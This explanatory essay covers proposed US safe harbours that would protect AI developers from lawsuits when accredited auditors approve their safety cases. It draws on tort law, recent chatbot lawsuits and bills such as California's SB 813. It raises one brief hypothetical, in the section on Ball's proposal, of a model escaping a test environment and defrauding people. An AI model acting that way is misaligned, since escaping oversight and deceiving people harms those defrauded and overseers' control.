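# Safe harbours from AI liability based on safety cases approved by accredited auditors

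## How the bargain works and the law it would change

A safe harbour is a rule that gives a defendant legal protection for meeting conditions set in advance. Legislators and campaigners in the United States have proposed one for artificial intelligence. A company that builds an AI system would explain in writing why the system is safe enough, and an outside auditor accredited by a public agency would check the argument. The auditor's approval would give the company more protection against lawsuits from people harmed by the system. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the version that the advocacy group Fathom has been promoting in state legislatures, in which companies opt in, show that they meet a heightened standard of care in some area of risk, such as children's safety, and get some protection from lawsuits.

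Engineers call the written argument a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer can't just present good test results or list the best practices it followed, but has to explain why they show that the risk is acceptable. The conclusion holds only for the stated setting.

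Accreditation is the agency's decision that an auditor is competent and independent enough to do reviews that have legal effect (statutes also use the terms "license" and "designate"). Approval is the auditor's conclusion that a particular safety case meets the required standard. No public official has to examine the AI system itself. Recent American laws and bills call an accredited auditor an independent verification organization, or IVO.

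### One product, from safety case to lawsuit

Marlow, an invented company, builds a language model. A pharmacy chain wants to put the model on its website to answer customers' questions about their medicines. Marlow is the developer and the pharmacy chain is the deployer.

Before Marlow starts, the legislature has set the reward for approval and the kinds of lawsuit in which approval counts, and the agency has accredited a handful of auditors. Marlow hires one of them, Northgate.

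Marlow then writes the safety case, so it chooses the claims and the boundaries. The case covers one version of the model, on the pharmacy's website, for adult customers, with a filter that passes questions about combining drugs to a human pharmacist. In Marlow's tests, the filter misses one such question in 2,000. If customers ask 100,000 of these questions a month, the model will answer about 50 of them without a pharmacist. Marlow argues that the model gets nearly all of those right, so very few customers will receive dangerous advice. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards described in the safety case.

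Northgate's reviewers decide whether the argument is sound. They can demand more evidence, refuse approval, or approve with conditions, such as keeping the filter on. If they approve, Northgate reports the approval to the agency, which enters it in a register without repeating the review. The entry lists the model version, the permitted use, the conditions and an expiry date.

Marlow's board still has to decide whether to release the product. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as documents for such "go/no go" decisions: a developer writes one, a reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator acts on it. The bargain also gives the document a use in court, where it may not be read until years later. If the scheme is voluntary, Marlow could instead skip the auditor, release the product anyway and risk a jury finding it liable.

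Eight months later, a customer named Ruth Hale, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks the assistant whether she can use ibuprofen for her back. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The filter misses her question, and the model's reply is that she can. She spends three weeks in hospital with internal bleeding and sues Marlow and the pharmacy chain.

### What the injured person has to prove

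Hale's most likely claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is part of tort law, the body of law under which people sue over injuries. She must prove that each of the four elements of negligence is more likely than not.

- **Duty.** Marlow owed her reasonable care. This is often the easy part where the injury is physical. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain, a company generally owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.
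- **Breach.** Marlow fell short of reasonable care, perhaps because a competent developer would have built a better filter.
- **Causation.** The shortcoming led to her bleeding, and an injury of that sort was foreseeable.
- **Damage.** She suffered a real loss, here the injury and the hospital bills.

Marlow's approval bears on breach. Its lawyers produce the entry in the register, and a judge would ordinarily look first at whether the approval fits the facts: was this the approved version of the model, in the approved use, before the expiry date, with the filter switched on? If the pharmacy chain had turned the filter off to save money on pharmacists, Marlow might lose its protection because of something another company did. (Whether the pharmacy chain can shelter behind Marlow's approval is one more thing the legislature has to write down.)

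If the approval does fit, its effect depends on how strong a reward the legislature chose. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court must conclude that Marlow took care unless Hale brings enough evidence against it. An affirmative defence is harsher on Hale because her claim fails once Marlow proves the approval, even if everything she says is true. Any part of her claim that survives goes to the jury.

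Without a safe harbour, Marlow could still show the jury its safety case as evidence of care, but that might not be enough to win. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability, unless a legislature has said otherwise. A safe harbour law would create such an exception for developers with approved safety cases.

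The safety case may also help Hale. A defendant can often escape liability for an injury that nobody could have foreseen, but Marlow will struggle to argue this because it has put in writing that its filter will miss some questions about combining drugs. The same applies to misuse by criminals. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies' own public warnings about misuse make that harder to argue. Some courts may still shield developers, as courts have sometimes shielded gun manufacturers even where the misuse was foreseeable.

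Causation can be even harder to prove. Hale has a chat log containing the bad advice, but someone whose bank password was stolen with the help of an AI model may never learn that a model was involved, let alone whose it was. Victims who don't learn this can't sue the developer, so an approved safety case makes no difference to them.

### Strict liability, and whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They could conceivably extend it to developing powerful AI models, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges are reluctant to add new activities.

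Product liability is the more immediate route. It covers injuries from defective products and combines strict rules with rules much like negligence, in a mix that varies by state. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are using it to sue OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that strict product liability applies and that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

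A presumption that Marlow took reasonable care is a good defence to a negligence claim, but it doesn't help against a claim that doesn't depend on whether Marlow was careful. The legislature could write a broader protection that defeats product claims too. If it grants only the presumption, the value of an approval depends partly on whether courts consider a chatbot a product.

Courts have not settled whether AI software is a product under liability law. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, and reported that software is most often not considered a product unless it comes inside a physical one. In the first big ruling on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge did treat an app as a product, at least for some claims. A Florida mother had sued Google and the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI over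 her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected.

Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads it as a finding that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question is still open. The ruling's wording favours the first reading, but it is one trial judge's decision on whether a case could go ahead, and no higher court will review it. The companies agreed in principle to settle in January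 2026, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

K.G.M., a California case about social media, came out differently. The court decided that the platforms are not products, so the product claims never reached the jury, but the plaintiffs still won on negligence, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that on June 9, 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and YouTube. The companies had relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge answered that the harm came from the platforms' design, not their content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

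If judges treat chatbots as the *K.G.M.* court treated Instagram, injured people will sue mainly for negligence, and a presumption of reasonable care would protect developers against their main legal risk. If judges follow *Garcia*, plaintiffs could avoid the presumption by suing under product liability, at least in states where that liability is truly strict.

The cases that could decide this are under way in California, where a court brought together twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026. The motion behind that order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discusses eight of them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four include a claim of negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety statute can itself count as carelessness, based on California's ban on aiding suicide. OpenAI's filings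 describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". If the court agreed, product liability would not apply to it.

OpenAI is making the same argument in Florida, where it faces suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on November 25 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

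Headlines about plaintiffs' early wins can mislead. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that OpenAI must defend a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. But Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the dispute was over whether the suit could run alongside a similar one in state court. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

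One recent suit closely resembles Ruth Hale's. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

State governments are suing too, on a different theory. Eight attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. A safe harbour limited to private injury suits would not cover these cases. Connecticut's new programme does nearly the reverse. It gives AI users who apply to a state department a presumption of compliance with consumer protection and privacy law, according to the law firm Holland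 & Knight (2026).

### Other safe harbours, and audits without one

"Safe harbour" can also mean protection from legal liability for researchers who test AI systems for flaws in good faith. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, records a number of public comments in favour of protecting these researchers, though some commenters doubted that AI companies should get protection for the harm their own systems do. Marlow's safe harbour protects the company whose system has the flaws, rather than the researchers who look for them.

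The older and better-known safe harbour comes from copyright law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an online platform can avoid paying damages for pirated material that its users upload if it meets conditions such as promptly removing the material when the copyright owner complains. No auditor reviews the platform beforehand, and the protection covers infringement by users rather than by the platform.

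People more often confuse the safe harbour with the audit itself. A legislature can order companies to undergo audits without giving them a safe harbour. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require annual independent audits of large developers and continuing assessments of the very largest by licensed IVOs, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A company that ignores such a duty breaks the law, but complying does not by itself give it a new defence against someone like Hale.

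A state can also set up a voluntary certificate. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot programme in which IVOs assess whether AI products meet state safety standards, according to Fathom, which campaigns for the model. A certificate may impress customers, insurers and perhaps a jury, but the jury can decide how much weight to give it.

An audit scheme is a safe harbour only if passing the audit brings a legal reward. A legislature can attach that reward to a compulsory audit or a voluntary certificate, or leave it out, as California did with SB 813. An early text of the bill presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The official summary of the version enacted in September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), provides for state-designated IVOs but mentions no protection from lawsuits.

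## The argument for trading liability for outside review

The argument for this bargain has five steps. Courts will be slow and unpredictable in judging whether AI developers took care. As a result, developers will take too much or too little care. Outside experts could set a better standard in advance. Developers will submit to those experts only if they get something in return, and that should be protection from lawsuits. Critics have attacked every step, and someone could support outside review without supporting legal protection in exchange for it.

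### Dean Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the leading version. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the group that promotes IVO laws. Under the plan, a legislature creates a commission to license private bodies that have the technical and legal skill to oversee AI companies and can show that they are independent of those companies. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that opts in picks a body, which certifies that the developer meets the standards and audits it once a year. In exchange, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

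Ball would have the bodies certify whole companies, partly because developers update their models almost every week. Marlow's approval, by contrast, covers one version of one model in one use. Ball's plan lets each body choose its methods, so a body could demand a safety case, though the plan doesn't require one.

The protection doesn't cover the developer's own use of its models, so a company whose model escaped from a test environment and started defrauding people would still have to pay. It also doesn't cover claims under statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights law. A developer loses the protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or by failing to follow the standards. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, which strips the protection from every developer the body certified. Ball hopes this will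 stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

Ball also offers weaker versions. The protection could apply only below some level of harm, for instance $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the developer would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, the developer could get a rebuttable presumption against every tort claim instead of full protection against claims about misuse. Ball thinks some companies might not bother to join for that.

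Ball's main version would protect Marlow only against claims that arise from misuse of its model. Marlow would have no protection against a claim by Ruth Hale, because she asked an honest question and got a dangerous answer. But it would be immune from a claim by a pensioner whom a fraudster had cheated using the model. Under the presumption version, Marlow would have some protection against both claims.

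### "Courts will judge AI slowly and unpredictably"

If legislatures do nothing, Ball expects judges and juries with no particular expertise to write the first real safety standards for AI. The injuries that happen to come before them will determine which questions they settle. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a ruling that other courts can follow. Juries have also awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If Manus injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame.

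Ball also points to the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and towns struggled to buy insurance because nobody could predict what courts would make them pay. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims, who receive roughly half the money, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, see the delay as an advantage. A court decides after the harm has happened, when more is known, and sets damages to match the size of the harm. In the meantime, each company can choose the precautions it thinks are worth the money. A regulator has to choose precautions now, while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that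 tort law can work without settling that disagreement first. A company that thinks the warnings are overblown can expect to pay little, but it will pay a lot if it turns out to be wrong.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs and so have a stake, argued in a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that courts can already weigh a company's compliance with good outside standards. A safe harbour would therefore make the most difference when the standards were bad, because the company would otherwise have lost.

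That is a good answer to the objection that juries know too little, but it deals less well with timing. Marlow has to decide this year how much to spend on its filter, and a verdict in 2031 will come too late to help.

Ball also argues, on grounds that don't depend on how good the courts are, that AI is a platform technology like the telephone network or the electricity grid. People cheated by a swindler over the phone can't sue the phone company. Ball imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the spring's owner should be liable for everything drinkers do with that intelligence.

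The negligence inquiry may be much narrower than that. According to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, the plaintiff has to prove that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran all the standard tests is therefore unlikely to be liable when a criminal gets round its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. If Weil is right, careful developers already have most of the protection Ball wants to give them, and a safe harbour is worth most to a developer that skipped a precaution its auditor didn't ask about. The suits against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting may show whether Ball or Weil has read the law correctly.

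The telephone comparison has another weakness, which Ball partly acknowledges. Many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, and they didn't get to choose whether to opt in.

### "Uncertainty makes developers take the wrong amount of care"

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that negligence law alone can produce the wrong amount of care when a company doesn't know what standard the court will apply. The full derivation is in an earlier working paper of the same title (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987).

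A company that takes a level of care x spends C(x) on it and causes expected harm A(x), which falls as x rises. The best level for society, x*, minimises C(x) + A(x). But the company pays for the harm only if a court later decides that it took too little care. If the chance of that is R(x), the company minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x), so it may choose a level of care other than x*.

A company that might not be held liable for the harm it causes has less reason to take care. But extra care also improves its chances in court, which saves it money beyond what it saves by preventing accidents. Suppose a company at x* expects to cause $10m of harm and has an even chance of losing in court. Spending another $1m on care would prevent about $1m of harm, but the company would have expected to pay only half of that, so it saves $0.5m. If the extra care also cuts its chance of losing by two percentage points,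 it saves a further $0.2m. The total saving of $0.7m is less than the $1m spent, so the company takes less care than it should. If the extra care instead cut the chance of losing by 20 points, the company would save $2m on top of the $0.5m and would take more care than it should.

Wide uncertainty about the standard is like the two-point case, because a little more care hardly changes the odds of being found liable, while narrow uncertainty is like the 20-point case. In 1987 Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with wide uncertainty. AI is a natural candidate now. That supports Ball's argument, because it suggests that courts alone won't make developers take enough care and that a minimum standard set in advance could help.

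The model's next result is much less helpful to a safe harbour. When the minimum works alongside negligence law, it is usually best set below x*, because the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to go beyond the minimum to x*. The minimum has to equal x* only if there is no liability. An auditor whose approval ends lawsuits therefore has to get the standard exactly right, while one whose approval leaves them in place can set a modest standard. The model assumes that everyone knows the minimum and that the regulator always enforces it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument also needs one more mild premise.

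### "Outside experts can set a better standard"

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between lawsuits and regulation. In the case of AI, these factors do not clearly favour either one.

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than the authorities do. AI developers usually do.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. A small developer with a powerful model could.
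- **Escaping suit.** Regulation works better when victims may never sue. The victim of an AI-assisted bank fraud may not know whom to sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money only after something goes wrong, while a review costs money every time. But each lawsuit can cost far more than a review.

Ball's private bodies are meant to address the first of these factors. Ball argues that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress underfunds them even when both parties support their work, as with the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Private bodies could use AI to write tests and monitor compliance, and developers might trust them with commercial secrets.

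Weil doubts that any reviewer can do the job yet. An approval system needs someone who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and people disagree about which AI risks are acceptable. Weil also argued in an earlier essay that even best practices may not be good enough, since nobody has solved the technical problem of making powerful AI systems reliably safe. Sometimes the responsible choice would be to hold a model back until the techniques improve, but a reviewer who checks for best practice would still approve it.

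A well-made safety case should avoid that problem because it can't rest on best practice alone, but the reviewer still has to judge the argument.

According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a serious flaw in lawsuits because society relies on developers to find these risks, since few other people can. For example, Marlow's written estimate of what its filter misses would count against it in Hale's suit, and a company that never measured its filter would have an easier time, at least on that point.

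Ramakrishnan makes a strong argument for outside review but also defends negligence law, and wants courts to extend it to more of the harm that AI does. Under this proposal, government bodies or neutral experts would check that developers are looking for risks and dealing with them. A safe harbour might make developers more candid with their auditors, but a law requiring them to look for risks might do the same.

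### "Developers won't accept review without a reward"

Ball's scheme is voluntary, so it needs an incentive. Developers who dislike it can stay under ordinary tort law, and Ball welcomes this as a market test of the two systems. (It tests which system developers prefer. The people they might injure don't get to choose.)

The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that trust could be enough incentive for companies to seek certification, since deployers, consumers and government buyers would all have reason to prefer a certified product. Ball partly agrees, writing that certification may do more for an AI company's reputation than a fine could do to discipline it. If that's true, legislators may be offering legal protection to companies that would have sought certification without it.

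A coalition of California groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, objected that if review is a good idea, the law should require it. A practical reply is that requirements are hard to enact. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A bill offering developers liability protection in exchange for review might have a better chance of becoming law.

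That reply was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now. Congress is considering compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act, and California appears to have enacted SB 813 without the liability protection. How many developers sign up in California anyway will show whether Ball was right that they need that protection as an incentive.

### "Protection from lawsuits is the right reward"

Ball chose tort protection as the developer's reward because the private bodies would work to prevent physical injury and loss of property, the harms tort law mostly deals with. If legislators wanted the bodies to police algorithmic bias too, Ball would add protection under civil rights law.

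Protecting companies from lawsuits weakens their incentive to be careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Under the version of SB 813 then before the committee, which withheld protection only in cases of intentional misconduct, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Such companies would also have a reason not to look for problems, since problems they didn't know about couldn't be used to prove intent. The committee predicted a "check-the-box" approach, in which developers do only enough to get certified.

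Ball's plan would handle that example better. It excludes self-driving cars, it protects developers but not the companies that buy from them, and a developer that knew of a serious danger and carried on could lose its protection for recklessness. But a developer can be careless without being reckless. Suppose Marlow hears in March that criminals have found an easy way round its safeguards, puts off the repair until after a product launch, and passes its next audit in December. If that was merely careless, the people defrauded in between have no claim against it. Weil makes the general point that approval gives a company little reason to keep improving afterwards, while liability lasts as long as people use the product.

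*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) gives the most careful defence of a safe harbour. It models whether companies go into business at all. Because courts make mistakes, even a company with a safe product risks paying for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented, and this risk keeps some useful products off the market. An expert regulator can reassure such companies by checking them in advance and limiting their liability.

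If the regulator also makes mistakes, the best limit on liability depends on the careless companies it approves. If their products would do more good than harm even without proper precautions, approval should protect companies from liability completely. Otherwise, approval should reduce damages without eliminating them, so that some careless companies stay out of the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer thought complete protection might suit some drugs with very large benefits, but not cars or aircraft.

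By this test, a pharmacy chatbot might qualify for full protection if it helps enough people that even a sloppy version is worth having, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon almost certainly would not. The theory also assumes that society gains more from a product than its maker does, and that the government can't subsidise the product instead. Weil thinks the fear of lost innovation is exaggerated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have good reason to build it even when they have to pay for the harm it causes.

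### Two developers and a $2bn disaster

The same safe harbour can make one company more careful and another less careful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2bn of harm. The developer can spend $3m on a precaution that cuts the chance to 0.7%, then another $5m on a second that cuts it to 0.4%. Without an approved safety case, the developer must pay for any harm, up to everything it owns. One developer could pay the full $2bn, while another has only $500m and can't lose more than that. Lawyers call the second company judgment-proof.

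Each developer adds what it spends on precautions to what it expects to pay in damages:

| Precautions | Chance of disaster | Spending | Total cost, solvent developer | Total cost, developer with $500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $0 | $20m | $5m |
| First only | 0.7% | $3m | $17m | $6.5m |
| Both | 0.4% | $8m | $16m | $10m |

Under ordinary liability, the solvent developer takes both precautions because doing so gives it the lowest total cost, $16m. The smaller developer takes neither, because most of the money saved would be other people's.

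Under a safe harbour that requires only the first precaution for approval and gives full immunity, either developer can get approval for $3m and never pay damages. The solvent developer drops the second precaution, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.4% to 0.7%. Its victims lose the full compensation they would otherwise have received. The smaller developer starts taking the first precaution, because $3m is less than the $5m it would otherwise expect to pay in damages, and the chance of disaster falls from 1% to 0.7%. Its victims lose their claim to the $500m, but they could not have recovered the other $1.5bn anyway. Their expected uncompensated loss falls slightly, from $15m to $14m.

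If approval were stricter and required both precautions, the solvent developer would take both and gain immunity for $8m, so the chance of disaster would be no higher than under ordinary liability. But the smaller developer would decline, because approval would cost it $8m and going without costs it $5m. In a voluntary scheme, a standard strict enough to keep the richer developer careful can therefore lead the poorer one to opt out.

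Ball's $500m threshold has a similar effect. If the protection disappeared for harm above that level, approval would not shield developers from liability for this disaster. The solvent developer would again take both precautions, and the smaller developer would again take neither.

The example leaves out the auditor's fee, the developer's reputation and the mistakes that courts make. Even so, it's hard to tell whether a safe harbour makes AI safer without knowing how much developers could pay in damages and how much auditors require of them. A lax standard does the most harm when it covers companies that the threat of lawsuits already keeps careful, and it's hard to get other companies to join a voluntary scheme unless it requires little of them.

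### Strict liability, the opposite policy

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023, proposes making the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. Its 2026 model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1bn of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Following industry practice is no defence under the bill, so an auditor's approval wouldn't be one either. Developers also can't defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own.

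Each frontier developer that contributed to the model could have to pay the full damages and then recover the others' shares from them. Deployers and ordinary users face no liability under the bill, and a contract that tries to pass the developer's costs on to them is void. Existing law still governs smaller harms, such as Hale's.

Weil supports strict liability because courts in negligence cases examine too few of the defendant's choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer used the standard safety techniques, not whether it should have built the model at all. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider whether to build the model itself. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes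 more account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer.

Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of the smaller developer. In the table, developers already pay whether or not they were careless, and the company with $500m still takes no precautions. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would make a developer pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the smaller harm it caused. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could in effect charge for harms 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure. If there are only ten, Weil concedes, the threat would probably be too weak to deal with the worst risks.

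Compulsory insurance is another possibility. If the smaller developer had to insure against the full $2bn, and its insurer could see which precautions it took and set premiums accordingly, it would face costs similar to the solvent developer's and would take both precautions. But as Weil and Arnold point out, insurance tracks risk only when the insured can be held liable. If the developer has full immunity, its insurer has no claims to pay and therefore no reason to ask about the second precaution.

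## How strong the protection is in court

An auditor's approval can end a lawsuit or have no effect on it, depending on a sentence or two in the statute. American legislators have tried several versions of this wording since 2025.

### One hospital death under eight rules

Calder, another invented company, sells an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself. Hospitals use it to keep medication records consistent when they move patients' files between computer systems. An accredited auditor has approved Calder's safety case for exactly this use.

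The agent misplaces a decimal point and changes a 71-year-old man's daily dose of the heart drug digoxin from 0.125 mg to 1.25 mg. Nurses give him the recorded dose for three days, and he dies. His family sues Calder for negligence. They show that Calder's main rivals all ran a test in which a second program compares every dose before and after the agent edits a file. Calder skipped that test, and its auditor never asked for it. Suppose the test would have caught the error, nobody at Calder knew about the fault, and the approval was valid throughout.

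The table runs from the rule that protects Calder most to the one that protects it least.

| Legal effect of approval | What happens to the family's negligence claim |
|---|---|
| Immunity | A judge dismisses it, probably before the family has seen Calder's internal documents. |
| Affirmative defence | It fails once Calder proves that the approval covered this version and this use. |
| Presumption of care that only "clear and convincing" evidence can defeat | It can go to a jury, but the family must show that carelessness was highly probable. |
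| Presumption of care that puts the burden of proof on the family | It goes to a jury, and the family must show that carelessness was more likely than not. |
| Presumption of care that vanishes when contrary evidence appears | The skipped test makes the presumption vanish, and the jury decides as in any other case. |
| Cap or bar on punitive damages | The family can win full compensation but little or nothing on top as punishment. |
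| Admissible evidence | The jury hears about the approval and the skipped test, and weighs them. |
| No effect | Ordinary law applies, and the jury may well hear about the approval anyway. |

The biggest difference in protection is between an affirmative defence and the presumptions. Under a presumption, a jury can still find that Calder should have run the test, whereas under an affirmative defence nobody decides that question.

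Immunity and an affirmative defence usually lead to the same result, but immunity reaches it sooner and more cheaply. A defendant who relies on an affirmative defence has to prove it, so the family can demand documents to check, for instance, whether Calder had changed the agent since the audit. In doing so they may also learn about the skipped test, which they might never discover under a strong immunity.

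The exceptions to the protection can matter more than its label. Suppose an engineer had emailed a manager in March to ask for the comparison test, warning that someone could die, and the manager had refused to pay for it. That email might save the family's claim if the law withholds protection for recklessness, but not if it does so only for intentional misconduct, since nobody at Calder meant to hurt a patient.

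### Why a presumption of care does so little

A presumption of care adds little protection for developers in a negligence case, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness.

California's Evidence Code recognises two kinds of rebuttable presumption. One affects only the burden of producing evidence. The court must assume that Calder took care until the family introduces evidence that could support the opposite finding, after which the presumption no longer applies. A family with no such evidence would have lost even without the presumption. Here, expert testimony that competent developers run the comparison test would probably be enough to remove it.

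The other kind of presumption affects the burden of proof. It lasts until the verdict, and the family has to persuade the jury that Calder was careless. The family would have that burden anyway, so the trial is much the same, except that the judge might tell the jurors that the law presumes Calder was careful. In a close case, that could sway some of them.

A legislature that wanted the presumption to protect developers could raise the standard of proof needed to defeat it. If Calder's experts argued that the comparison test was new, or that it often missed such errors, the family could still show that carelessness was more likely than not, but might fail to show that it was highly probable. Legislators could also limit the grounds for defeating the presumption to a fixed list, such as proof that the developer lied to its auditor. That would bring the presumption close to an affirmative defence.

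Dean Ball suspected that some companies wouldn't join a voluntary scheme that offered only a rebuttable presumption. They would have good reason not to if the presumption is an ordinary one and the claim is for negligence. The presumption doesn't help against a strict product liability claim.

A cap or bar on punitive damages, by contrast, affects the size of the award rather than who wins. Courts award punitive damages to punish conduct much worse than carelessness. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Calder's skipped test probably wouldn't qualify, so the bar would cost this family nothing. It would matter if Calder had known about the decimal fault and hidden it. A bar without exceptions therefore mostly benefits the companies that behaved worst. Connecticut addressed this in its 2021 law on data breaches, which exempts companies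 with a recognised cybersecurity programme from punitive damages unless they were grossly negligent. A bar for AI would also rule out Weil's plan to use punitive damages to charge developers for near misses.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 went through three of these rules in under 18 months. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill and Fathom sponsored it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom hoped to become one of the private certifiers that the bill would create.

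The text of March 26, 2025 provided an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage if a certifier's approval was in place when the injury happened. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The committee called this near-total immunity. The family in the hospital case would have had no claim against Calder. They would have had none against the hospital either, even if its pharmacists had ignored a warning about the dose, because the defence wasn't limited to developers.

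A coalition of California groups pointed out that, because the defence was tied to the date of the injury, a developer would keep its protection while the certifier was withdrawing approval. In the coalition's example, an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The passengers' families couldn't recover damages from the developer if the certificate was still valid that day and the developer hadn't meant to hit the plane. The committee added that the defence would undercut SB 243, a separate bill to let people sue over companion chatbots. If a certified chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, the family would lose the right to sue that SB 243 was meant to give them.

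Consumer groups opposed the bill because of the shield. The technology industry opposed it too, even though its members stood to benefit. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the Attorney General's office, which would choose the certifiers, lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. The committee listed only Fathom and 21 individuals in support, so developers apparently didn't want legal protection enough to fight for this version of it.

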